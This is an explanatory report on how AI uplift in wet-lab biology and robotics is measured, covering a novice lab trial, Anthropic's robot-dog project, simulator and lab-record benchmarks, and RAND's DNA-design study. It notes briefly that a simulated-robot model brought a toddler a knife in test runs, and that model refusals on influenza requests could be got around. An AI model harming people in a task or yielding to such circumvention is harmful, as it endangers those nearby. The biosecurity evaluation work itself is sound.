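Before the recount, the trial could easily be read as proof that the need for hands-on skill protects against misuse. Researchers often call this skill tacit knowledge, or know-how that is hard to write down. Sandbrink divides it into types that he expected AI to affect differently. "Somatic" knowledge is physical, like the muscle memory of using a pipette, and he expected AI assistants to leave it largely unchanged. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of tricks that someone could explain but that instructions seldom include. "Communal" knowledge is spread across specialists in different fields. He thought AI could make the last two types easier to get.

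*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the bodily part of tacit knowledge is a poor defence because people learn it quickly. Its estimates draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio.

| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a whole procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
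| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Working out the cause of a new kind of failure | Years |

Jia and colleagues also note that many students and amateurs already do such work. But most students have teachers and a procedure that others have tested, so their work is weak evidence of what a person could do alone.

Active Site's internet group is a better test because it had neither teachers nor AI models. In that group, 78% learned to handle small volumes accurately and 55% kept cells alive to the required standard. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. These results fit the estimate of weeks without supervision, and they suggest that the need for basic manual skill alone would not stop most people.

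We can't conclude from the low success rates on the later tasks that those tasks required more dexterity. A large share of the failures on the DNA task came from poor planning. For the virus task, people first had to succeed with the cells, then choose a suitable material and finish in the time that remained. Nobody has published a similar recount for that task, so its 12% and 18% success rates could reflect poor choices, poor handling or running out of sessions.

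Some of what looks like manual skill is visual judgment. A novice may handle a dish correctly but not notice that the cells are unhealthy, and so be unable to tell the model about the problem. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that sterile technique and judging cells by eye are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. If so, improving a model's written answers would have limited benefit, but a model that could watch the work or show people what to look for might help more.

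The trial also left out large parts of a real project. Participants didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or use the product of one task in the next, and the team had simplified the DNA task. These simplifications made the trial easier than a real project, but the short sessions and eight-week limit made it harder, since a determined person could practise for a year.

### Putting old questions to new models

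The models in the trial are now old. Participants mostly relied on models available in June 2025, because GPT-5 arrived only on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. METR's Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, helped set it up. In a post on lessons from that work, METR (2026) reports that it took four people more than a year of dedicated effort, and that skilled staff were harder to find than money.

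Assessors can update part of the result more quickly by using the recorded conversations. They give a newer model a question that a participant typed in 2025 and check the reply against the known answer. This is more realistic than using a question written by an expert, because a novice's question may leave out details or be confusingly worded. The choice of DNA pieces suits this method well because it has one correct answer and doesn't depend on what happened at the bench.

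Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that the 2025 models made, and now recommend the right pieces and the right method. The newer models also cope much better with badly written prompts. The researchers conclude that a new trial with more advanced models could find more uplift.

The finding about bad prompts makes it harder to separate model error from user error. If a participant asks which pieces to use without attaching the list, a 2025 model might respond with a guess, and the resulting failure looks like the participant's fault. A request for the list from a 2026 model would have prevented it. People may therefore use newer models more successfully without learning anything, because fewer of their mistakes lead to failure.

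But a replayed question can't show what the participant would have done with a better answer. In the British medical study, models often named a relevant condition and people still left it out of their final answer. Participants in Active Site's trial could consult several models at once, so someone with one correct answer and two wrong ones might have followed the majority. Someone who had already ordered the wrong pieces might have kept using them even after getting a better answer.

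Only the first message in a conversation is a fair test of a new model, because each later message was a response to what the old model had said. If the old model recommended the wrong pieces and the participant asked how to join them, the new model would receive a question about a plan it would never have proposed. It could correct the plan or answer the question, but neither reply would show how the conversation would have gone with the new model from the start. An assessor could have another model play the participant from that point on, but simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones.

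The same limits apply to any test built on fixed requests. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests how well models plan this type of DNA work by giving a model one request and scoring the reply. The paper notes that scientists usually hold a conversation, where the model could ask which materials are available or revise the plan after a result. It also notes that the model used as a judge sometimes graded inconsistently, and that the test doesn't measure whether anyone gets better results at the bench.

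Replaying the DNA questions therefore shows that one cause of failure has become less common. It doesn't show how much success rates would now rise, because the trial's result combines the models' errors with the participants' errors and manual skill. The SecureBio and RAND researchers also expected models to be most useful for choosing the DNA, so progress there is weak evidence of progress at a step where the model has to work from a novice's description of cloudy liquid.

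A new trial could separate these causes by adding a third group that works from an expert's correct plan, without a model. Failures in that group would mostly reflect a lack of practical skill. If people with a 2026 model did as well as this group, the model's planning would no longer be limiting them, and if they did better, the model would be helping with the laboratory work too. If they did worse, their conversations would show whether the model had given them a bad plan or they had failed to follow a good one. The third group would require about 75 more people in the laboratory for eight weeks, and more than that if success remained as rare as it was in 2025.

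The answer would affect how seriously people take the risk. In the companion forecasting study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents said that if a future trial showed fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. They evidently thought much of the danger depends on things other than a novice's success at these tasks. With fivefold uplift, about a third of people with models would complete the core tasks, and even a trial the size of Active Site's would almost certainly detect that.

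## Programming a robot dog: two human teams and then the model alone

In August 2025, Anthropic had two teams of its own staff program a robot dog, one with Claude and one without. The test took one day, which made it much easier to repeat with a newer model than an eight-week test would be. In a follow-up published in June 2026, a newer Claude model did most of the same tasks with almost no human help, 19 times as fast as the team that had used Claude. Both the model and the amount of human involvement had changed, and the project has better evidence that the new model was more capable than that people had been slowing the model down.

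### A day in a warehouse

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes the first experiment. The company randomly split eight researchers and engineers, none with much experience with robots, into two teams of four. One team could use Claude (the leading version was then Opus 4.1), and the other could use only the internet. Both had to get a robot dog to bring a beach ball back to a patch of fake grass.

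Both teams first steered the robot with the manufacturer's controls, without AI. Next they had to connect their own computers to the robot, read data from its camera and lidar (a sensor that maps the surroundings with laser light), and write a program for steering it. Finally, they tried to write a program that would make the robot find and fetch the ball with nobody steering.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. Neither managed the last one, fetching the ball automatically. Both teams finished four of the programming tasks, which took 361 minutes in total without Claude and 181 minutes with it. If performance means speed, the uplift ratio is

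U = (1/181) / (1/361) = 361/181 ≈ 2.0.

Claude helped most with connecting to the robot. There were several ways to do this, and some of the advice online was wrong. The team without Claude believed some of the wrong advice, gave up on the easiest method, and still had no connection at lunch. The organisers eventually gave them a hint. Without it, the 361 minutes would probably have been longer.

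Once it had a video connection, the team without Claude was faster at writing the steering program and at tracking the robot's position, so U was below 1 for those two tasks. But the steering program written by the team with Claude showed live video, while the other team had to steer by occasional still images. On the tracking task, the team with Claude nearly finished in about the same time as the other team, but its map came out flipped. Instead of flipping it back, the team tried one member's completely different approach, which failed, and then returned to fix the first one. It wrote about nine times as much code as the other team, and Anthropic thinks some of that was a distraction.

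### Opus 4.7 on its own

Before the first experiment, Anthropic's staff had checked whether Opus 4.1 could do the tasks alone. It couldn't, because it got stuck connecting to the robot, like the team without Claude. In a second post, *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report three trials of Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at its highest effort setting.

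| Condition | Time for the four tasks both teams finished | Time for those four plus detecting the ball | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 min | Not finished | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude | 181 min | 264 min | 10,309 |
| Opus 4.7 alone, average of three trials | 9 min 35 s | 12 min 7 s | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7 was at least ten times as fast as the human teams on each of these tasks, and much of its code worked the first time. Its times varied little between trials, except that one attempt at detecting the ball took much longer, probably because it used an outdated detection method.

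A researcher still had to

- plug a laptop running Claude Code into the robot,
- type the opening prompt,
- approve the model's commands, and
- approve each move to the next task.

None of this requires knowledge of robotics, so for assessing misuse the test is close to a model-alone condition. But the human teams had lost a lot of time choosing between ways to connect, and the researcher who plugged in the laptop may have partly made that choice for the model. The opening prompt, which the post doesn't reproduce, could also have helped, since Anthropic knew by then where people got stuck.

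The follow-up left out the tasks that needed a person's hands. The researchers didn't ask Claude to use the manufacturer's controller. They confirmed that the steering program Claude wrote worked, but they didn't time anyone using it to fetch the ball.

### Why the ball was harder

Like the team with Claude, Opus 4.7 failed at the final task. It could get the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but couldn't control it well enough to bring it back. People using a controller had learned to do this with some practice. They saw the ball drift, related the error to their last push, and adjusted the next one. Ilie and colleagues think people are especially good at this kind of feedback loop.

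Connecting to a camera also involves a feedback loop, but the model receives either a picture or an error message, and the situation stays the same while it thinks. Steering a ball is much harder because the ball keeps rolling. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic study, models usually took 5 to 15 seconds to respond to a message with one or two images, even without extended reasoning. That is far too slow to steer a rolling ball one message at a time, so the corrections have to come from a program that runs on its own. Whoever writes the program must anticipate how the ball will respond to each push. A researcher with more robotics experience than the original volunteers did write such a program, so the robot was capable of the task. Ilie and colleagues consider it very likely that current Claude models could do the same with more time and a better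 harness, but they haven't shown this.

Models also have trouble detecting that they are off course. Berman and colleagues had several models steer the same type of robot to a table about 25 feet away. Older models sometimes missed the table and reported getting closer as they moved away from it. No model completed a full loop of the office corridors with any harness the researchers tried. The researchers made only a few runs on the real robot, but the failures resembled those in their much larger set of simulations.

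Speed matters less for a fixed arm, which can wait between movements without falling over. This is relevant to robots that run biology experiments. The newest results with arms are much better than anything in Project Fetch. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control simulated robot arms in 42 tasks. Astra chose each movement after seeing the result of the last, and succeeded 22.5% of the time on average, more than any of 40 publicly listed programs trained specifically to control robots. GPT-5.5 managed only 0.9% with the same controls. But Astra succeeded in just 4% of attempts at tasks that needed precision, well below the best of the specialised programs, and it had difficulty with moving objects. A model of late 2026 might still do better with the beach ball than Opus 4.7 did, but the task requires pushing a rolling object accurately, and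 Astra is still bad at both precision and handling moving objects.

### Two changes at once

Each human condition had only one team, so one good programmer on the faster team could have accounted for much of the twofold difference. Anthropic acknowledges the small sample and notes that its staff use Claude every day. Losing it disoriented them, which probably made the gap wider than it would be for people who had never relied on AI. Opus 4.7's times were fairly consistent across its three trials, but those trials don't measure how much human teams vary.

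A 19-fold difference is too large to attribute to one unusually slow team. The change of model is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the team had Opus 4.1 and the solo trials used Opus 4.7. The next table shows which combinations Anthropic tried.

| Model | Team with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 181 min | Could not do the tasks |
| Opus 4.7 | Not tested | 9 min 35 s |

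In the right-hand column, no people are involved and only the model is meant to change, and the result goes from failure to a success that took under ten minutes. This is the project's best evidence that the model improved, although Anthropic gives few details of the Opus 4.1 check and the harness may also have changed. In the top row, the model stays the same and removing the people turned success into failure, so people were essential with Opus 4.1. The 19-fold figure compares the top left of the table with the bottom right, where both the model and the human involvement differ, so it can't show the effect of removing people.

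The missing condition is a team of non-roboticists using Opus 4.7. Call its time on the four tasks T minutes. Then

181/9.6 = (181/T) × (T/9.6),

where the first factor is the gain from giving a team the newer model, and the second is the further gain from taking the people away. If T were 20 minutes, the newer model would have made the team 9 times as fast, and removing the people would have added only a factor of 2. If T were 90 minutes, those factors would be 2 and 9. Both cases give the same 19-fold total, and nothing Anthropic measured favours one over the other.

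The new team would need the same software and effort setting as the solo model, and its members would have to be newcomers, because the original participants have already learned how to connect the robot. Several teams would be better than one. They might give Claude the tasks and wait, in which case T would be close to ten minutes. They might also interrupt it, argue about its choices or pursue their own ideas, as the first team did.

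The same gap affects the synergy ratio S. In 2025, Opus 4.1 alone scored zero, so S equalled U, at about 2. Using the 2026 solo time in the formula would not give a synergy ratio, because the team and the solo run used different models. The result, 9.6/181 or about 0.05, could lead readers to conclude wrongly that working with people wastes nearly all of a model's ability.

Other studies have kept the model fixed and changed the condition, and they found large effects even with no people involved. Berman and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview a pointer that reported which object was at a chosen spot and how far away it was. The model's success rate on ten tasks with a simulated arm rose from 6% to 32%. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, gave Claude models the same everyday situations as written scenarios and as a simulated robot to control.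 The models nearly always behaved safely in writing. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers chose situations likely to cause failures, so this is not the rate to expect in everyday use. Still, given these results, we can't safely assume that the differences in setup between the two parts of Project Fetch had no effect on its results.

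### From helping people to working alone

Anthropic wrote in a 2025 post that "uplift often precedes autonomy". Ilie and colleagues expand this into three stages: models first help people, then people help models, and finally models can do the work largely by themselves. They say they have seen this pattern in cybersecurity and that it is starting to appear in robotics.

We can define these stages more precisely by comparing the conditions. In the first stage, people with a model do better than people alone, who do better than the model alone. In the second, the model alone does better than people alone, but people can still improve on its work. In the third, people add little or nothing to what the model does alone.

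The 2025 experiment fits the first stage. In the 2026 trials, the model did five tasks largely by itself, but nobody tested whether people could still have improved on its work, so Project Fetch provides no evidence of the middle stage. On the final task, a person with robotics experience could still do what the model could not.

A later test with a drone comes closer to comparing models with people who use AI. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes how staff at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, worked with coding agents to program a drone to find and follow a person in an office. They divided the job into five parts and used their own programs as the standard for models working alone. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the standard on four parts in its best simulated runs, but on only three on average. It could not build an accurate map of the office, and when it controlled the real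 drone, it mistook a wall for a doorway and flew the drone into it. A model can thus reach the third stage on most parts of a job without being able to finish it. Anthropic adds that people and AI together could do better than the standard, so a model that beats it may still benefit from human help.

Even at Anthropic, most AI research is still collaborative. According to Mediafax's *Claude, asistentul AI creat de Anthropic, își va dezvolta următorul model*, a Romanian report of an Associated Press story, the company says Claude leads 26% of its research and development, meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. About 90% of the work involves collaboration with Claude, which doesn't yet work fully autonomously. These are the company's own measurements, but they suggest the middle stage can last a long time even where models are already strong.

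The stages don't always come in this order either. In the British medical study, models alone were good at naming relevant conditions before they were any help to the public. An assessor who tested the model alone only after a trial had shown uplift would have missed this ability.

When uplift does come first, it may not give much warning. Opus 4.1 needed a human team to program the robot dog, and at most ten months later Opus 4.7 was reported to be able to do most of the programming alone. The work on Active Site's laboratory trial took longer than that.

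## Simulated instruments and recorded experiments in place of a laboratory

Anthropic could repeat the robot-dog test quickly because a robot responds at once. Cells take days to grow no matter which model gives the instructions, so assessors who want to test every new model on biology often replace the laboratory with something faster. They may use a simulator, which computes a result for each experiment the model requests. They may give the model records of a real experiment and ask what the results mean or what to do next. Or they may set a task the model can finish on a computer, such as designing a piece of DNA, and have staff make the product afterwards to see whether it works.

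The table shows how much of the feedback loop remains in each case.

| Substitute | Proposing a step | Carrying it out | Observing the result | Revising the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The model chooses | Software computes the effect | The model receives computed readings | The model can try again many times |
| Records of a past experiment | The model chooses, usually once | A laboratory did the earlier work, following its own plan | The model reads real data from that work | The model never learns how its own choice would have turned out |
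| Software task with a laboratory check | The model produces a design | Staff make the product | Staff see whether it works | The model has usually finished by then |

A model can learn from its own choices in a simulator, but the results are only as realistic as the equations behind them. Recorded experiments have all the messiness of real data but limit the model to experiments that someone has already run.

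### Choosing experiments on a simulated system

*Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab* (Duan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SciGym, a benchmark built from a public collection of equations that biologists have published to describe living systems. Each set of equations describes how substances react with each other, for instance when a cell passes on a signal. Software can solve the equations to show how the amount of each substance changes over time. SciGym contains 350 such systems, and the researchers tested AI models on the 137 smallest, which have fewer than ten reactions each.

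The AI model gets a list of the substances and has to work out the reactions. In each of up to 20 rounds, it can change the starting amount of a substance and receive the resulting curves, write code to analyse them, or submit its answer. The researchers replaced the substances' names with random codes so that the model couldn't recognise a published system and recall the answer.

| Model | Error in predicted curves (0 is perfect) | Share of proposed reactions that were correct | Share of real reactions found |
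|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.32 | 38% | 32% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.36 | 32% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.46 | 35% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.42 | 24% | 18% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.60 | 25% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.63 | 15% | 8% |

Even the best models found only about a third of the reactions. They did worse at finding modifiers, substances that change the speed of a reaction without being used up. When a correct answer had to include modifiers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's two percentages fell to 21% and 17%. Any experiment shows which substances are disappearing and which are building up, but finding a modifier requires guessing that a substance is one and then designing an experiment that varies it. These scores therefore suggest that the models were weak at choosing experiments as well as at analysing them.

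All six models did better with experiments than when they had to answer straight away. But Duan and colleagues also removed the tools for running code in the comparison without experiments, so some of the improvement may have come from being able to calculate. The models' answers also predicted the curves less well when the researchers changed the starting amounts, which can happen when a model fits the data it has seen without finding the reactions that produced them.

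A perfect score may be impossible because changing the starting amounts doesn't always provide enough information to identify every reaction. All six models date from April 2025 or earlier, and no one appears to have published scores for newer ones. SciGym is therefore more useful as an example of how to build such a test than as a measure of what models can do now.

Its experiments are also much more informative than real ones. Every substance is visible at many points in time, and the readings have no random error. Suppose that in a real laboratory, doubling one ingredient raises the amount of product by 10%, while repeated measurements vary with a standard deviation of 15%. With n measurements for each amount of the ingredient, the standard error of the difference is 15 × √(2/n) percentage points. To make a difference of 10 points twice as large as its standard error, the experimenter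 needs

10 = 2 × 15 × √(2/n), so n = 18.

That makes 36 measurements to learn what would take two in SciGym. A model that does well in SciGym may still not know when to repeat a measurement, because SciGym never requires repeated measurements.

### Operating simulated equipment

SciGym carries out every request perfectly, so it can't test physical skill. Lan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested that skill in *AutoBio* with simulated robot arms that operate simulated laboratory equipment, including centrifuges, mixers and pipettes. They modelled the instruments on videos of real ones and gave them working displays, screw threads and knobs that click into position. The 16 tasks are easy (such as closing a machine's lid), medium (such as unscrewing a tube's cap) or hard (such as setting a mixer through its control panel).

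Lan and colleagues tested π0 and RDT, two openly available robot-control models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The models showed significant weaknesses in precise movement, in interpreting camera images and in following instructions. These results are weak evidence about chatbots, which are built differently, although GPT-6 Astra also did poorly at precise work with simulated arms.

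The simulation also simplifies the physics. It treats the surface of a liquid as flat and ignores waves and pouring, so a robot arm can't spill a sample by tipping a tube. Later simulators fill some gaps. *DexBioLab* (2026) adds flames, vapour and bubbles, which change the robot's camera images. *Pipette* (2026), which introduces another simulator, describes biological laboratories as less explored than factories, chemistry and general object handling.

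In AutoBio, someone has already decided what the robot should do, while in SciGym the model decides and the software does the work without error. Neither benchmark therefore requires the model to tell a bad plan from bad execution, which fixing the broken calendar program did require. A simulator that tested this would have to compute how, for example, a loosely closed cap affects the sample, and then give the model only the resulting strange reading.

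### Decisions from a laboratory's records

Real records already contain such readings. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) has 20 tasks built from the records of real work in drug discovery and genomics. (It is a different benchmark from LAB-Bench, which the study of novices used.) Each task gives the model the records that existed when the laboratory had to make a decision, without the laboratory's interpretation, and the model has to commit to a next step. The researchers score its answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

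Five models attempted each task once, using their developers' own harnesses.

| Model | Criteria passed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.8% | 34% to 48% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.5% | 33% to 49% |
| Grok 4.7 | 29.6% | 23% to 37% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 28.2% | 23% to 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.4% | 13% to 24% |

The models were better at interpreting results than at acting on them. They passed 47% of the criteria that required identifying something, but only 21% of those that required choosing, committing or ranking. On the 70 criteria about designing experiments, Opus 5.5 did best, with 9%. No model passed any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

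The models also tended to fail in the same places. There were 182 criteria, out of 406, that all five models failed. One task was to compare two ways of preparing DNA, using curves that showed the sizes of the resulting fragments. All five models chose the curve with the larger main peak and ignored a broad shoulder that showed some of the DNA was still uncut. The laboratory had chosen the other method. Taking the majority answer from several models would not have helped.

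The 41% partly reflects how hard the researchers made the tasks, because they reworked any task that a model passed too easily. It therefore isn't the share of everyday laboratory decisions that these models would get right. The answer key records only what one laboratory decided. Biologists checked every task, but nobody ran the experiments that the models preferred, and some of those might have worked just as well.

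Gamow Labs, the company behind LabBench, also has an interest in the result. It sells biological data to AI developers, and low scores suggest that developers need more of it. The company's announcement ends with an invitation to work together.

OpenAI has the opposite incentive, since it benefits when its newest model does well. In November 2026, it published *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw laboratory data. OpenAI argues that benchmarks based on images from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday work, where experiments fail and observations conflict. It reports improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, as well as areas where models still fall short. These tasks involve interpretation, which was the easier part of LabBench, so good results on them would not contradict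 LabBench's low scores for choosing experiments.

MedChemBench, another OpenAI benchmark from the same month, tests both skills. It has 99 problems based on published drug research and is described in OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* In most problems, the model is given what the researchers knew at some point in a project, and the later results are held back for scoring. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the credit, GPT-6 Astra 83.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 58.2%. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 推出 MedChemBench 基准，评估 AI 辅助药物研发能力*, Astra earned 95.4% of the credit for reconstructing molecules from drawings, but only about half for choosing compounds and for predicting measurements.

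Two companies with opposite incentives found the same weakness, which makes the finding more believable. The overall scores differ by a factor of two, but they depend on how many easy parts each benchmark includes. MedChemBench also uses published work that a model may have seen in training, as OpenAI acknowledges, whereas LabBench's records are unlikely to be online.

A developer can reduce doubts about its own benchmark by giving part of it to outsiders. For *GeneBench-Pro*, also from OpenAI, outside experts reviewed 82 of the 129 problems. Their comments led to the redesign of problems whose answers the data didn't sufficiently determine. OpenAI also gave 50 unpublished problems to Artificial Analysis, an independent company, so that it could test models itself.

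### What a one-sentence hint changed

A model might fail a LabBench task because the records don't contain enough information. To test for this, Reilly and colleagues chose five decisions that every model had got wrong and added one sentence to each task, pointing to evidence already in the records. GPT-6 Astra then made the right decision in all five.

| Task | Score without the hint | Score with the hint |
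|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next two experiments on a drug | 20% | 75% |
| Reviewing a model of chromosome structure | 23% | 64% |
| Finding RNA that may code for proteins | 50% | 82% |
| Comparing evidence across sets of genetic data | 35% | 60% |
| Choosing how to prepare DNA samples | 35% | 40% |

The average score rose from 33% to 64%. On the last task, the right decision barely improved the rest of the answer.

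Astra attempted each task only once with the hint, so luck could have played some part, but it can't plausibly explain the whole result. Even if Astra had a 50% chance of getting each decision right on a second attempt without a hint, it would get all five right only about 3% of the time.

How much the hints gave away is harder to judge, because the people who wrote them knew the answers. In the drug task, a compound had strongly activated a signal in dying cells, but nobody had tested whether the signal was causing the deaths. Four of the five models proposed the right test and ranked it second. Astra's hint was to put first "the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander". This comes close to giving the answer to a model that had already thought of the test, but an experienced biologist might offer the same advice without having seen the laboratory's decision.

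Reilly and colleagues conclude that models have the knowledge but don't reliably use it. If so, a trained biologist working with Astra could do much better than Astra alone, because a biologist would be more likely than a novice to know which question to ask. The synergy ratio S might then be above 1, and the 41% may be too low an estimate of what an expert could achieve with the model.

A developer might also get some of the benefit without an expert by putting such general advice into the harness. An easy test would be to give the model all five hints on every task without saying which one applies. If the scores rose, reminders would have been enough. If they didn't, the expert's important contribution was knowing which hint fitted the task.

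### Making what a model designed

In the tests so far, nothing physical depends on the model's answer. RAND's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026) went a step further. The researchers built agents on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and asked them to design DNA for a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes short pieces of DNA in the user's own laboratory. Designing this DNA is one of the technical obstacles to building a virus.

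*Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026) gives a detailed account of the study, in which the agents used a simulated version of the machine's controls. They had to design pieces of DNA that would join into a complete gene. One target was the gene for a harmless glowing protein, and the other was part of an influenza virus.

Models released before GPT-5, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, consistently made one small mistake that would have stopped the pieces from joining properly. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro avoided it, and their designs reliably met every criterion, including expert review. The apparent jump in ability may have been a small improvement at a step where any mistake ruins the product. Someone who recognised the mistake could easily have corrected it, so a knowledgeable person using an older model might have succeeded where the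 model alone failed.

For the laboratory check, staff made the glowing protein's gene from a design by an agent running on o3, one of the older models. They put it into bacteria, and the colonies glowed green. The agent's written laboratory instructions needed only minor changes. RAND reports that every model produced coherent designs in some attempts, so the staff had probably used one of o3's better ones. The result shows that a model's design can work outside the computer, but not how often o3's designs would work or whether the newer models' designs work more often. Skilled people did the practical work and adjusted the instructions, so a novice might not have got the same result.

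Refusals also affected the scores. Claude Opus 4, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused every request involving influenza, and o3 and Opus 4 refused about half the requests for the harmless protein. The good results of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 must therefore come from the requests for the harmless protein. The researchers warn against treating the refusals as strong protection, because they did not seriously try to get around them and a person working with the model might do so more easily.

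In a later RAND study of an earlier step, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that agents could begin working with specialised biological software, which could make it easier for non-experts to use. They recommended testing separately whether agents can design things with the software. Even when an agent runs a program without errors, the output may not work in a laboratory.

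### Testing whether a substitute predicts real results

One working design is a start, but an assessor who wants to rely on computer scores needs many more comparisons. Suppose staff make n designs that passed the computer test, and all of them work. The lowest true success rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

0.05^(1/n).

That figure is 5% with one design, 74% with ten and about 90% with 30. A single success is therefore compatible with a method that usually fails.

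Staff also need to make some designs that failed the computer test. For example, they might make 40 designs that passed and 40 that failed, and find that 30 of the first group work. If only 4 of the second group work, the computer test is a good guide. If 28 of them work, the assessor learns almost nothing from the test, even though three-quarters of the designs that passed it work. The scoring may be too strict about details that don't matter, or it may miss the ones that do. The people who make the products and judge the results shouldn't know which designs passed, because they might take more care with those.

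When the result is a score on a scale, an assessor can plot laboratory results against simulator scores, as Bean and colleagues did for real and simulated patients. Each model should attempt several tasks. Newer models tend to do better at almost everything, so average scores may rise together in the simulator and the laboratory even if the simulator, like the simulated patients, predicts poorly which tasks will go wrong.

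Scores from human experts are also a useful check. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compares agents with PhD biologists on a benchmark of practical computer tasks. If people who do this work successfully in a laboratory score badly on the computer version, it is probably measuring something else, perhaps familiarity with the software or speed.

Even a well-tested substitute is valid only for the people and tasks it was tested on. Hong and colleagues note that models already did well on biological benchmarks when their trial found no significant benefit for novices in the laboratory. Assessors also can't make a dangerous product to check a prediction, so they use a proxy task, which is harmless and chosen because success at it should predict success at the dangerous one. That assumption needs its own evidence, such as scores that predict results across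 several harmless products.

All of this takes laboratory time, which the substitute was supposed to save. But an assessor can reuse the comparison for later models if the relationship holds. It may stop holding if developers train on similar tasks and the scores rise faster than practical ability, so assessors have to repeat the laboratory check from time to time. Repeating it is less urgent when a new model scores about the same as the last. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compared OpenAI's newest model with earlier ones on biology benchmarks and found mixed changes and no distinct jump.

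### Faults, delays and unrecorded handling

Assessors can make a simulator more realistic by adding one difficulty at a time and measuring how much the score falls. They could start with random error in the readings, then make an instrument read 10% too high. The second problem is harder to notice because repeating the measurement gives the same wrong answer, so the model has to test a sample whose correct value it already knows. A simulator whose instruments never fail gives the model no reason to run this check, and may reward it for saving a round by skipping it.

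The best experimental plan depends on how long results take. A model in SciGym can use all 20 rounds within one session. If each experiment took a week, 20 rounds would take almost five months, more than twice as long as Active Site's trial. An experimenter who waits a week for each result will run several experiments at once and include extra controls, while one who gets instant results can try things one by one. Reilly and colleagues similarly argue that models need a better understanding of what experiments cost. An assessor could allow only five rounds, or charge the model for time and materials, and see whether its choices improve.

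Unrecorded handling is much harder to simulate. A technician may leave a dish on the bench for an hour, or avoid an incubator they know runs warm. Records seldom include such details, and someone writing a simulator won't think of most of them. Missing details can also make a test based on records unfair to the model. If the laboratory chose an experiment partly because everyone there distrusted an earlier result, a model given only the records may make a sensible choice and still be marked wrong.

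## Model-designed experiments carried out by technicians and by robots

Three projects had models design experiments for real laboratories, where a warm incubator or a forgotten dish affects the results even if nobody records it. In one project, scientists carried out the experiments. In the other two, robots did most of the work while people prepared materials and kept the machines supplied. None of the projects relied on novices. All three teams reported better results after several rounds, but they chose different tasks, so comparing the projects can't show whether a model does better with people or with robots.

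### Scientists carrying out GPT-5's plans

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an experiment with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. The task, routine in genetic engineering, was to join two pieces of harmless DNA and get bacteria to take up the result. Each bacterium that does so grows into a visible colony, so the scientists could measure the effect of a change to the procedure by counting colonies a day or two later.

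GPT-5 proposed 8 to 10 changes to the joining step in each round, for a total of 44 over five rounds. The scientists carried them out, counted the colonies and uploaded the data. Each new prompt included the best results from the previous round but otherwise used fixed wording. The scientists postponed proposals that needed materials the laboratory didn't have. OpenAI says the scientists gave the model no further input "beyond clarifying questions". For the second step, where the bacteria take up the DNA, GPT-5 had a single round and no feedback. It proposed 13 changes, and the scientists tried them all and kept the best.

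Combining the best change to each step produced 79 times as many correct colonies as the original procedure from the same amount of starting DNA. The scientists ran this final comparison three times and confirmed the colonies' DNA. They also tested the new joining step without the two ingredients GPT-5 had added, and with only one of them. All of these did worse than the full version, so GPT-5's other changes to that step don't explain the whole gain.

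Most of the 79-fold gain came from the step that had no feedback loop. The single round on the second step gave a 36-fold improvement, and the five rounds on the joining step gave 2.6-fold. Multiplying the two gives about 94, which is much closer to the measured 79 than their sum of less than 40, although OpenAI calls the combined gain "additive". The 79-fold gain is therefore mainly evidence that one of GPT-5's 13 suggestions was very good. Only the 2.6-fold gain could reflect learning from results, and it may instead reflect luck, because more attempts give more chances of a good result. If GPT-5 had also proposed another 44 changes all at once, without seeing any results, the difference between the two sets would have shown how much the feedback helped.

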